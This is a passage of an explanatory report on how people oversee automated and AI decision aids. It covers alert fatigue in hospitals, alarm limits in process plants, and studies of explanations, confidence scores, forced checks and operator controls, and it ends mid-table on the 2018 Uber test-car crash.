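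Fatigue also means that nobody can set the threshold for one alert in isolation. A new pop-up about heart monitoring makes the sepsis alert a little less effective, but the case for the pop-up leaves this out. The people who approve alerts also face different consequences from the people who answer them. The committee members whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed described a low tolerance for missed events. They worried about safety incidents and citations from the hospital's accreditor, and one complained that colleagues did not trust clinicians to do the right thing. Such a committee can approve a series of alerts that each seem reasonable but together are more than the ward can manage.

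### Volumes and override rates in hospitals

Khan and Schnipper cite a study of a large academic health system in which interruptive alerts fired 53,106 times a month for inpatients. Staff spent about 71 hours a month responding to them, or just under five seconds per alert, which is too little time to reassess a patient. Another study they cite counted roughly 100 alerts a day for critical-care patients, and earlier research found that clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts. Alruwaili and colleagues report that override rates for drug-interaction warnings are consistently above 90%.

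Alruwaili and colleagues conclude that an override rate this high makes alerts nearly futile, but the rate alone can't support that conclusion. With a PPV of 14%, a nurse who judged every alert perfectly would still reject 86% of them. A 90% override rate could come from exhausted staff, or from attentive staff who see mostly bad alerts. Finding out which requires reviewing a sample of the overrides. One clinician in Boston described allergy warnings for patients who had already taken the drug six times during their latest hospital stay. Clinicians are right to override that warning, and the problem is an outdated allergy list.

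Acceptance rates have the same weakness. An information-systems specialist in Boston considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it even 20% of the time, while the clinicians judged an alert by whether it was accurate, relevant to the patient and worth the interruption. Accepting an alert also may not change anything. One clinician described agreeing that there was a problem and signing, then finding that the fix was on the previous screen.

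These interviews are better evidence of why alerts irritate people than of how many people they irritate, because most of the clinicians who took part were suggested by colleagues who thought they might be interested, and about 431 of those invited never replied.

### Alarm limits in the process industries

Plant engineers faced this problem earlier. Until the 1970s, operators worked in front of panels that displayed all the information at once, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021). Every alarm took up space and engineering time, so somebody had to justify it. Software then let engineers add an alarm with a mouse click, at almost no cost. Hospital alerts cost somewhat more. Khan and Schnipper cite a study that put the cost of creating 94 drug alerts at $252 to $518 each, plus 10 to 20% a year for maintenance. That is still a small sum for an alert that may interrupt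 people thousands of times.

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, reports that a pump kept feeding flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had closed, while the control system showed the valve as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it, and a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked out and exploded, some five hours after the trouble began.

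HSE lists the excessive number of alarms among the causes because it made the operators' response less effective. The list also includes poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it needed to be shut down. Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion on their own. But the control-room screens also lacked an overview of the process, and operators without one rely more on alarms to locate the fault.

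The industry now has numerical targets. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) draws them from ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a British guide:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
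| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

The first target is based on an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes per alarm, on average, to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover. That allows 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* repeats an account of an Esso plant where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift.

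An alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Floods need their own target because a low average alarm rate can hide them. Operators have little use for alarms while a plant is stable, and the IChemE Safety Centre notes that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when people need them most. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* warns that people can manage even ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

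These figures come from older editions of the two documents. The current edition of the British guide is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that this edition has new material on remote sites. IChemE Safety Centre cautions that the targets suit large plants with central control rooms and that other workplaces should set their own, so one alert every ten minutes isn't automatically the right limit for a nurse who moves between beds.

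She can adopt the reasoning, which starts from the time it takes to deal with one alert properly. The number of alerts a hospital can handle also depends partly on who receives them. Suppose checking a patient takes ten minutes and the 1,000 patients produce all their alerts in one day. If every alert goes to one specialist nurse, the looser setting creates 19 hours of work and the stricter one about seven. If the alerts are spread across 200 ward nurses, each gets fewer than one on average under either setting, and the question becomes how many other systems are interrupting them.

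### Severity tiers and repeated alerts

The process-industry targets also set the mix of priorities, with about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The IChemE Safety Centre sees a larger share of high-priority alarms as a sign that either the plant is grossly unsafe or its alarm priorities are wrong.

With tiered alerts, only the most severe interrupt the operator, while the rest appear as a flag or in a list. A coloured mark beside a patient's name disrupts the nurse much less than a pop-up, so C in the threshold rule is smaller and the threshold is lower. A 4% risk might justify the mark, while a pop-up might require a risk of 15%. One clinician in Boston was happy for an alert to block further work if the safety risk was high, and another suggested flags for the rest. AI Consult, a system that clinics in Kenya have used, sorts its warnings into red, yellow and green.

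Sorting alerts into tiers doesn't guarantee that people will believe the top tier. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. Three-quarters said they would trust AI advice about a stable patient, but only 44% would trust it about a critically ill one. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers may not predict what these clinicians would do at a bedside. If they do, staff will trust the AI least about the patients who trigger the most urgent alerts.

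Many alerts are repeats, which can be removed without hiding anything new. Engineers call an alarm that keeps switching on and off "chattering". If a patient's risk score moves back and forth between 14% and 16%, a simple system with a 15% threshold raises a new alert each time the score rises past it. One remedy is a deadband, a gap between the level that sets off the alert and the level that resets it. The alert fires at 15% and cannot fire again until the score has fallen below, say, 12%. Another remedy is a short delay, where the alert fires only if the score stays high for several minutes. This filters out brief sensor errors, but staff also learn about a real deterioration several minutes later.

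Operators can also "shelve" an alarm, or hide it for a limited time. The limit matters because people forget what they have hidden. On a ward, a shelved alert should also return early if the patient gets worse. One Boston doctor wanted the record system to recognise that a patient's blood pressure is always low and stop raising sepsis alerts because of it. That would remove a nuisance, but the patient can still develop sepsis, so it would be safer to compare new readings with the patient's usual ones than to switch the alert off.

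The IChemE Safety Centre recommends starting with the alarms that repeat most often, which engineers call "bad actors", because a few of them can make up much of the load. If that isn't enough, a team reviews the whole list. The team can test a proposed change on records from the past month or year to see how many alarms it would have removed, and should check whether any of those were true. The Boston hospital runs new alerts in what AI developers call shadow mode, where the system logs its output without showing it to anyone, usually for a few weeks before the alert goes live.

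### Timing and wording

An alert should fire early enough for the operator to act on it. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response and leave operators time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. If a plant technician needs ten minutes to restore cooling, an alarm five minutes before the reactor overheats is too late, however accurate it is.

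An alert that isn't urgent can wait for a suitable point in the work. Khan and Schnipper describe a doctor who is about to discharge a patient when a pop-up appears about a critical test result from five days ago that nobody has acknowledged. The clinical lead who gave this example thought it was the wrong moment, but added that the earlier moments were noisy too. Staff also do the same task in different ways, so no single point suits everyone. Several clinicians wanted less urgent alerts in the afternoon, when they write their notes, or in a batch they could clear together. Batching would suit an alert about a missing order for antiseptic wipes, but it would be dangerous for one about a patient who is deteriorating.

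Isabelle and colleagues worded their alert with a definite verb and put the words in the order of the actions. They told doctors in the alert to assess the risk of a clot in the lung before ordering a scan, and rejected vaguer versions, such as a statement that risk assessment can be performed. For the nurse's alert, "Check breathing rate and blood pressure in bed 6 now" is better than "Risk of deterioration may be elevated". The verb should still match the evidence. An alert that is right 14% of the time can justify telling the nurse to check a patient, but not to start treatment.

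Lee, Abdel-Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Prescribing*, improved the wording of three alerts by trial and error. Twelve clinicians tried the alerts, three in each of four rounds. Everyone in the first group found the guidance in a strep-throat alert unclear, so the designers added reasons and explained the options. The second group found the new text too long, so the designers shortened it. The third group understood it but wanted fewer clicks and a tone that did not question their judgment. All three participants completed the task in the fourth round, compared with two of three in the first. The average time fell from 86 to 65 seconds, and satisfaction rose from 2.3 to 4.0 out of 5.

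With three people per round, one participant can account for the whole improvement in completion. The completion rate for the viral-infection alert rose in the same way, but the average time did not improve between the first and last rounds, and satisfaction fell from 4.1 to 3.7. Nine of the twelve participants thought it important to read the strep-throat alert carefully because it was new to them, but few people would read it that carefully after seeing it 50 times.

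Participants particularly liked being able to fix the problem inside the alert, for example by ordering a test or choosing another antibiotic. The third group also asked for the likely choice to be selected in advance. Preselection saves a click but makes a wrong suggestion easier to accept. By contrast, when Darla and colleagues showed 11 clinicians mock alerts about intravenous fluids, ten preferred an opt-in design, in which the AI's suggestion takes effect only if the clinician chooses it. The designs also differed in other wording, which may explain part of the preference.

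### Fewer alerts or fewer errors?

A hospital that moves from the looser setting to the stricter one can report 63% fewer alerts and a PPV that has more than doubled. It will also miss three more deteriorating patients in every 1,000. Whether patients are better off depends on how many more of the remaining alerts staff act on, and neither of the hospital's figures includes that. Studies of alert design likewise differ in how close their measurements come to errors:

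| Study | What changed | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darla and colleagues | Design of mock alerts | Preference | 10 of 11 clinicians preferred opting in |
| Lee and colleagues | Wording and built-in actions | Task completion, time and satisfaction in test sessions | Completion rose; time and satisfaction varied by alert |
| Isabelle and colleagues | Three new alerts with patient-specific exclusions | False alerts on recreated records | False-positive rates of 11.1%, 0% and 0% |
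| Shah and colleagues, as Alruwaili and colleagues summarise it | Kidney-related drug alerts tailored to the patient | Clinically inappropriate overrides | Fewer than with standard alerts |
| The simulated formaldehyde plant | Alarms coloured by priority | Operator errors | Fewer, but only in the alarm flood |

Only the last two studies measured whether people made better decisions, and neither measured harm to patients or workers. Shah and colleagues' measure is more informative than a plain override rate because it separates mistaken overrides from sensible ones. In the simulated plant, colour reduced errors even though the number of possible alarms stayed the same, so an alert system can improve without producing fewer alarms.

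Studies of computerised prescribing, which usually includes alerts, report much larger improvements. Alruwaili and colleagues cite early evaluations in which serious medication errors fell by 55 to 83% after hospitals introduced it. These figures don't show that the alerts worked, because typed orders prevent errors from illegible handwriting and copying whether or not the system also interrupts the doctor. A later meta-analysis, which the same review summarises, found that errors of this kind fell by about 54%.

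## Do explanations, confidence scores and forced checks stop people following wrong advice?

After reading an alert or score, an operator still has to decide whether to follow it. Designers have tried to achieve appropriate reliance in four ways: explaining the AI's answer, displaying its confidence, making the operator think before seeing or accepting the answer (cognitive forcing), and instructing the operator to look for her own evidence.

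Any of these can raise the share of correct decisions without helping people catch the AI's mistakes. An operator can go wrong in two ways, and a single accuracy figure adds them together:

| | Operator follows the AI | Operator rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct decision | Error: good advice wasted |
| AI is wrong | Error: the AI's mistake goes through | Mistake caught, if her own answer is right |

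### How an average hides missed mistakes

Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right, F the share of right advice that operators follow, and R the share of wrong advice that they replace with a correct answer. Then

accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × R

When the AI is usually right, F matters far more than R. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and a hospital compares two invented screens:

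| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected (out of 900) | 45 | 27 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 100) | 80 | 95 |
| Total errors | 125 | 122 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 87.8% |

Accuracy is higher with screen B, but nurses who use it catch only 5 of the AI's 100 mistakes, compared with 20 on screen A. If following a wrong "low risk" rating does more harm than making an unnecessary check, the hospital should probably choose screen A.

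*Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Angel Ortmann Lee, 2026) summarises a Wharton business school study in which people answered reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Compared with unaided reasoning, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. When participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they accepted its answer about 80% of the time. If the effects on accuracy stayed the same however often the assistant was wrong, even one that was wrong 60% of the time would raise average accuracy by about 1 percentage point (0.4 × 25 − 0.6 × 15).

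Some experiments can't measure R. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation the researchers acknowledged. In such a test, an explanation that only makes people more compliant scores as well as one that helps them think.

How well people choose between the AI's judgment and their own also depends on how good they are at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same interface and the same level of AI accuracy for different tasks, two of which gave opposite results:

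| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the birds, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. With the hotel reviews, they did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust their own judgment, while people who are hardly better than chance cannot.

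Their meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 found the same pattern. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

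A hospital may still need to keep the nurse when the model scores higher. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that legal, ethical or safety reasons sometimes rule out full automation, and the fair comparison is then between people using the model and people working alone. But if models keep improving, more operators will be in the same position as the hotel-review checkers.

### Heat maps in a factory and on chest X-rays

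An explanation is meant to give operators something to compare with their own knowledge of the job. For images, it is often a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the regions that influenced the AI's answer.

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested heat maps in two experiments with people doing tasks from their own line of work. In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, of which 28 were defective. In 2024, 113 radiologists in the United States each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, which were present in seven. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heat map. Nobody was told how accurate the AI was.

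The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the defective items people correctly rejected and the sound ones they correctly passed.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
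| AI alone, balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

Both the factory workers and the radiologists made better decisions with heat maps, and took no longer to make them. The factory workers followed more of the AI's correct advice and less of its wrong advice, but the radiologists followed more of both.

The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The radiologists' lower rate of rejecting wrong advice is therefore based on only five images and may be due to chance. Because the AI made so few mistakes, catching them accounts for little of the improvement, even in the factory. Per 200 boards, workers with heat maps wrongly overruled the AI about ten fewer times on average, but caught only about 0.5 more of its mistakes. The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heat maps. They improved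 by correctly clearing about four more of the 43 healthy X-rays.

Two features of the factory experiment may have inflated the result. Senoner and colleagues excluded two workers who approved every board. Employers would particularly want to know about such workers, although the findings held when the analysis included them. Senoner and colleagues also note that 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, a higher share than participants would normally see. Inspectors who see one bad board in a thousand may look less carefully at both the board and the heat map.

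Other clinical tests have found smaller benefits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* is a review that rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a map of the important pixels was added. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In another of the eight, 118 people without medical expertise compared three kinds of explanation. They preferred "counterfactual" explanations, which show how an image would have to differ for the AI to change its answer, and rated them highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those ratings measure whether people like an explanation, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could also be rated highly.

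### A biased model that showed its bias

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians notice when a model's reasoning is bad. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2022 and 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. They judged two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model, and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw heat maps meant to explain the model's output.

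The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps showed the bias by highlighting signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
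| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points of accuracy lost with the biased model, and that difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study doesn't prove that heat maps are useless against a biased model. But clinicians who saw the biased model with heat maps were still clearly less accurate than they had been without AI.

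These clinicians knew that pneumonia occurs in the lungs, but may not have realised that a heat map centred on the collarbone is a reason to disregard the prediction. Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A short instruction might have helped, such as "If the coloured area lies outside the lungs, ignore the score", but the experiment did not test one.

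### When an explanation makes the answer cheap to check

The factory's heat maps and the X-ray heat maps look alike but show different things. In the factory, software marked possible defects by finding places where a board differed from a faultless one. A worker could compare a marked spot with the reference picture of a good board that everyone had on screen, and tell within seconds whether it was a defect. The X-ray heat maps marked the regions that mattered most to the model's prediction, and the radiologist still had to decide whether a shadow was a lesion.

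This would explain why heat maps helped factory workers reject wrong advice but did not help radiologists or Jabbour's clinicians. Other explanations are possible, since the tasks, the people and the AI's accuracy also differed. But comparing one spot in two pictures takes little expertise, which fits another of Senoner and colleagues' results. When they repeated the factory task with online workers who had no experience of inspecting circuit boards, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points among the professionals.

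The invoice agent can explain itself in either way. Suppose it has matched a payment to the wrong invoice. It could write, "Matched because the amount and date fit this supplier's usual pattern." The same explanation would fit a correct match, so it can persuade the office worker without helping her spot the error. Or the agent could open the two original documents side by side with the order numbers marked. If the numbers differ, she will see it quickly. The agent has to show the originals because its own summary may repeat the mistake.

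A designer can test an explanation by asking how it would look if the AI were wrong, and whether the operator would notice the difference without knowing anything about the model. Jabbour's heat maps do look different when the AI is wrong, but an operator who knew nothing about the model would not notice. For many decisions, an explanation can't point to anything the operator can check quickly. A nurse can't look up whether the patient in bed six will deteriorate tonight, so the best explanation for her may be the few readings that raised his score, which at least let her discover that one of them came from a slipping cuff.

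The evidence on explanations has shifted since 2024. In their first meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference, and they advised researchers to put less effort into the subject. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pool 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, however, the gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

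That association is a weak reason to add explanations to a screen. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways. People with AI advice can also do better than people alone just by following right advice more often, even if they follow wrong advice just as often. In the new analysis, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

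The same update found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, compared with both people alone and whichever of the two did better alone. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind, too few to support a conclusion. If the finding holds up, having the office worker handle the supplier she knows while the agent handles the routine matches may work better than having her check everything the agent does.

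### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows the operator how likely the AI's answer is to be right. To be useful, it has to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers marked 80% are correct. The operator can then save her attention for the doubtful answers.

Suppose the invoice agent makes 1,000 matches. It marks 900 as 98% certain and 100 as 70% certain. If those figures are right, the first group contains about 18 mistakes and the second about 30. The office worker can find nearly two-thirds of the mistakes by checking only the 100 doubtful matches.

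Now suppose a large supplier changes its numbering system, and only 90% of the "98% certain" matches are correct. That group now contains 90 mistakes, and the display directs her attention elsewhere. Confidence scores depend on the model and the data engineers used to calibrate it, so they are least reliable after drift. They also can't reveal the kind of bias Jabbour's team built in. A model that diagnoses pneumonia based on old age may assign high confidence to that diagnosis for an 85-year-old with healthy lungs.

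Experiments provide little evidence that showing an AI's confidence corrects how much people rely on it. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing confidence had no significant effect. In the online experiment *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants who were shown the AI's confidence whenever it was low did no better than those who saw only an explanation.

People can also make the opposite error and wrongly reject an AI verdict given with high confidence. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports this for verdicts that accuse someone. When people review suspected fraud or cheating, a higher confidence score may therefore not have the effect its designer expects.

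The arithmetic in the invoice example suggests that confidence scores are better used to sort the work. If the doubtful matches are at the top of the list, the office worker doesn't need to understand what 70% means. She should still check a few randomly chosen "certain" matches, because otherwise nobody will find out that the supplier has changed its numbering.

### Making people think before they see the answer

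Explanations and confidence figures work only if people pay attention to them. Cognitive forcing tries to guarantee some thought by changing the order or speed of the work. *To Trust or to Think* compared three versions:

- Answer first: participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
- Delay: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
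- View on request: the suggestion stayed hidden until participants clicked a button.

Answering first gives people something to compare with the AI's suggestion, and a disagreement may make them curious about the reason. A delay gives people time to form an opinion but doesn't make them do so. A button that shows the suggestion on request lets people avoid it altogether, and the researchers expected those who had asked for an explanation to take more interest in it.

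The task was to look at a picture of a meal, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. The AI was simulated and right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrate on the plate. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. The results for finding the right ingredient were:

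| | No AI | AI with explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The "AI with explanation" column includes the people who saw the confidence line. All three forcing designs also included the explanation, so the comparison isolates the effect of the forcing.

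Forced checks more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without any AI did even better on those questions. Wrong advice had lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forced checks recovered 19 of them. They did not improve overall accuracy. When the AI was right, the averages imply that people were slightly less accurate with forced checks than without them, at roughly 67% and 72%. The researchers did not report that comparison, so the difference may not be real, but a design that makes people doubt wrong advice could easily make them doubt right advice too.

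If both effects carried over unchanged to an AI that was right 95% of the time, forced checks would save about one correct answer in every 100 cases and lose nearly five. They could still be worthwhile where following wrong advice does much more damage than rejecting good advice, as with a drug dose, but probably not for routine invoice matches.

Forcing also helped participants more if they enjoyed hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The researchers asked participants how much they enjoy it and divided them at the midpoint. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the half who enjoyed it more went from 2% to 11% correct when the AI was wrong. The other half went from 3% to 6%, a change that was not statistically significant. So forcing may help least with people who enjoy hard thinking less, the group an employer most wants it to help.

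The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but the choice among them matters for operators who have to catch cases the AI misses. A delay or a button does nothing for a patient the AI hasn't flagged, because there is no suggestion to hold back. If the nurse records her own level of concern for every patient before the scores appear, she may notice the one the AI missed. This adds the least work where she already makes that assessment on her rounds.

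All of this evidence comes from people who spent about 15 minutes on tasks involving pictures of food and had little at stake. An operator who sees the same 30-second message every day may start doing something else while it is displayed.

### Telling reviewers to find evidence

The most relevant recent test on working reviewers comes from the Duolingo English Test, an online exam whose results universities use in admissions. One of its AI systems alerts human proctors to typing patterns that suggest a test taker is copying text instead of composing an answer. The proctors then watch that part of the video and decide whether to uphold the alert.

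Lee, who works on the exam's security, describes an experiment published in October 2025 as *When Machines Mislead*. The researchers took old sessions in which nobody had cheated, added fake alerts for copying at specific moments, and gave the sessions to proctors as ordinary work. The proctors regularly scored above 90% on the company's accuracy checks, yet they upheld half of the fake alerts. Planting errors like this is also a general way to test an interface.

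The team then rewrote the guidelines to tell proctors that an AI signal is only a preliminary alert, that the decision is theirs, and that they must find independent evidence in the video before upholding a flag. The model and the screen stayed the same.

| | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated alerts rejected | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine alerts rejected | 9% | 13% |

The guidelines were tested in successive studies, not on randomly assigned groups, so proctors may have improved for other reasons, such as experience or a rumour that some alerts were fake. The percentages are also estimates from a statistical model. Still, unlike the food experiment, these studies used trained people doing what they believed was their normal job.

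Whether the change is an improvement depends on how many alerts are false in real use. If 100 of 1,000 alerts were false, the new guidelines would stop 21 more false accusations and let 36 more cheats through. If 300 were false, they would stop 63 more and let 28 more through. The two effects balance when about 16% of alerts are false. Lee reports a 1% false-positive rate for the detector, which is not the share of its alerts that are false. An exam board might accept the change even below 16%, since a falsely accused candidate can lose a university place or a visa. If "genuine" only means that the detector really raised the alert, some of the additional rejections of "genuine" alerts were probably correct.

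The instruction requires the proctor to identify what in the video shows copying, which is impossible if nobody copied. Asking only whether the AI is right makes it easy to say yes. An interface could add the same check by asking for the time in the video at which the evidence appears. With approval prompts, which ask a person to allow an AI agent's next action, the person usually only has to click.

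Lee gives a second example of a badly framed question. Proctors received an alert that the software had detected headphones and had to answer whether to flag the session. A proctor who saw a hearing aid would answer no, since hearing aids are allowed, and the system would record a detector error, even though the detector had correctly spotted something that looks like a headphone. Asking separately what is in the picture and whether it breaks the rules would protect the test taker without training the detector on a false label.

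### What friction costs

The time that forced checks take is easy to underestimate. The factory workers spent about five seconds on each circuit board, so 200 boards took roughly 17 minutes. A 30-second delay on every board would bring that to nearly two hours, but Senoner and colleagues allowed only 35 minutes, to match real conditions. Answering first can take even longer, because the operator does the whole job herself before the AI contributes anything, so she loses most of any time the AI would have saved.

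Forcing designs can also make a system less popular. In *To Trust or to Think*, participants rated them as more complex than the simpler designs (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average, participants' trust in the system and wish to use it again were not significantly lower with the forcing designs. Both were significantly lower among people who enjoy hard thinking, who also gained most from these designs. Across all the designs, people tended to do worst on wrong advice with the systems they trusted and preferred. A hospital that chose its interface by a satisfaction survey could therefore pick the one whose users catch the fewest mistakes.

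Common advice on interface design also favors reducing mental effort. Azadi and García-Peñalvo list explainability and attention to mental effort among the elements that improve clinical systems, and they value ease of use because it reduces mental load. This is good advice for finding a patient's record or entering a dose, but when a clinician decides whether to accept a diagnosis, some of the mental effort goes into checking it.

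One compromise is to add friction only where it is likely to improve a decision. *To Trust or to Think* proposes software that would predict these cases, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and how much the user enjoys hard thinking. Lee recommends matching friction to the stakes. The nurse, for example, could record her own view before seeing a score that would send a patient home or to intensive care, and just read the score in other cases. But a rule based on the AI's uncertainty would miss its confident mistakes, so some randomly chosen cases should also get forced checks.

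## Which controls can a non-specialist use safely?

An operator who thinks the AI is wrong needs a control she can use without understanding the model. Controls range from accepting a suggestion, which leaves the system running as before, to stopping the system, which ends everything it was doing, including anything useful. The table gives one reasonable design for each control.

| Control | What the operator must know | What the system does next | If nobody responds |
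|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | What a plausible answer looks like | Carries out the suggestion | The suggestion lapses at a stated time |
| Edit | The right value | Uses that value and shows what else changes | The draft stays a draft |
| Override | A reason to doubt this output | Drops the output and records the reason | The output waits, then goes to a colleague |
| Pause | That something is wrong, even if not what | Finishes or undoes the current step, then waits | The pause holds and someone else gets an alert |
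| Hand over | Who is free and able to take over | Keeps working until that person confirms | The system moves to a safe state |
| Stop | Only that there is danger | Moves to a safe state and stays there until someone resets it | Automatic protection has to act |

Editing requires more knowledge than stopping, because the operator has to supply the right answer. The office worker can do this because she knows which invoice a payment belongs to. The nurse can't calculate a better risk score, but she can correct a blood-pressure reading that went into it. Accepting can also do more than an operator expects. If accepting closes the March accounts and also emails three suppliers, the button should read "Accept and send 3 emails".

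Designers can easily overlook the last column. If the office worker goes to lunch with 12 matches waiting, the agent could post, drop or hold them. Posting them treats her absence as consent. Holding them is safer until a payment falls due, so each match needs a visible deadline and a colleague to take over if she isn't back by then.

### Overriding a faulty risk score

Operators can sensibly override an AI's output only if they have evidence that didn't come from the AI. Call screeners at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had such evidence. They decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, most cases came with a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

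A software fault gave the model wrong inputs, often zeros instead of the values in the county's records, so some scores on the screen were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had done, using data on 11,802 referrals.

| Score on the screen | Share investigated |
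|---|---|
| 11 to 15, but should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| 11 to 15, all other cases | About 30% |
| Marked for mandatory investigation, all cases | 66% |
| Marked for mandatory investigation, but should not have been | 57% |

The screeners were good at catching scores that were too low, but less good at catching scores that were too high. More than half of the investigated cases in the first row led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that score range, so the screeners had apparently picked up a real need. But they also investigated most of the families the tool had wrongly marked, and showed no clear sign of correcting inflated scores below the top range.

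De-Arteaga and colleagues think several things made these overrides possible. The screeners had heard the call, which the model had not used. They could open the county's records, which still held the correct history, and they had time to read them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study is retrospective, so it can't show which of these mattered most. Screeners hired later may not have the same habits.

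The tool showed a score without its inputs. Showing the inputs might have revealed the zeros, but it might also have discouraged screeners from opening the records. As with the invoice agent, a link to the original records would probably be safer.

Overrides corrected individual cases but did not fix the fault. A short list of reasons on the override screen, such as "records show history the score missed", would have given the county's engineers a pattern to investigate.

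### Handing over with a second to spare

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and its operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She had a brake and a steering wheel, and using either would have switched the system off at once. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds:

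| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
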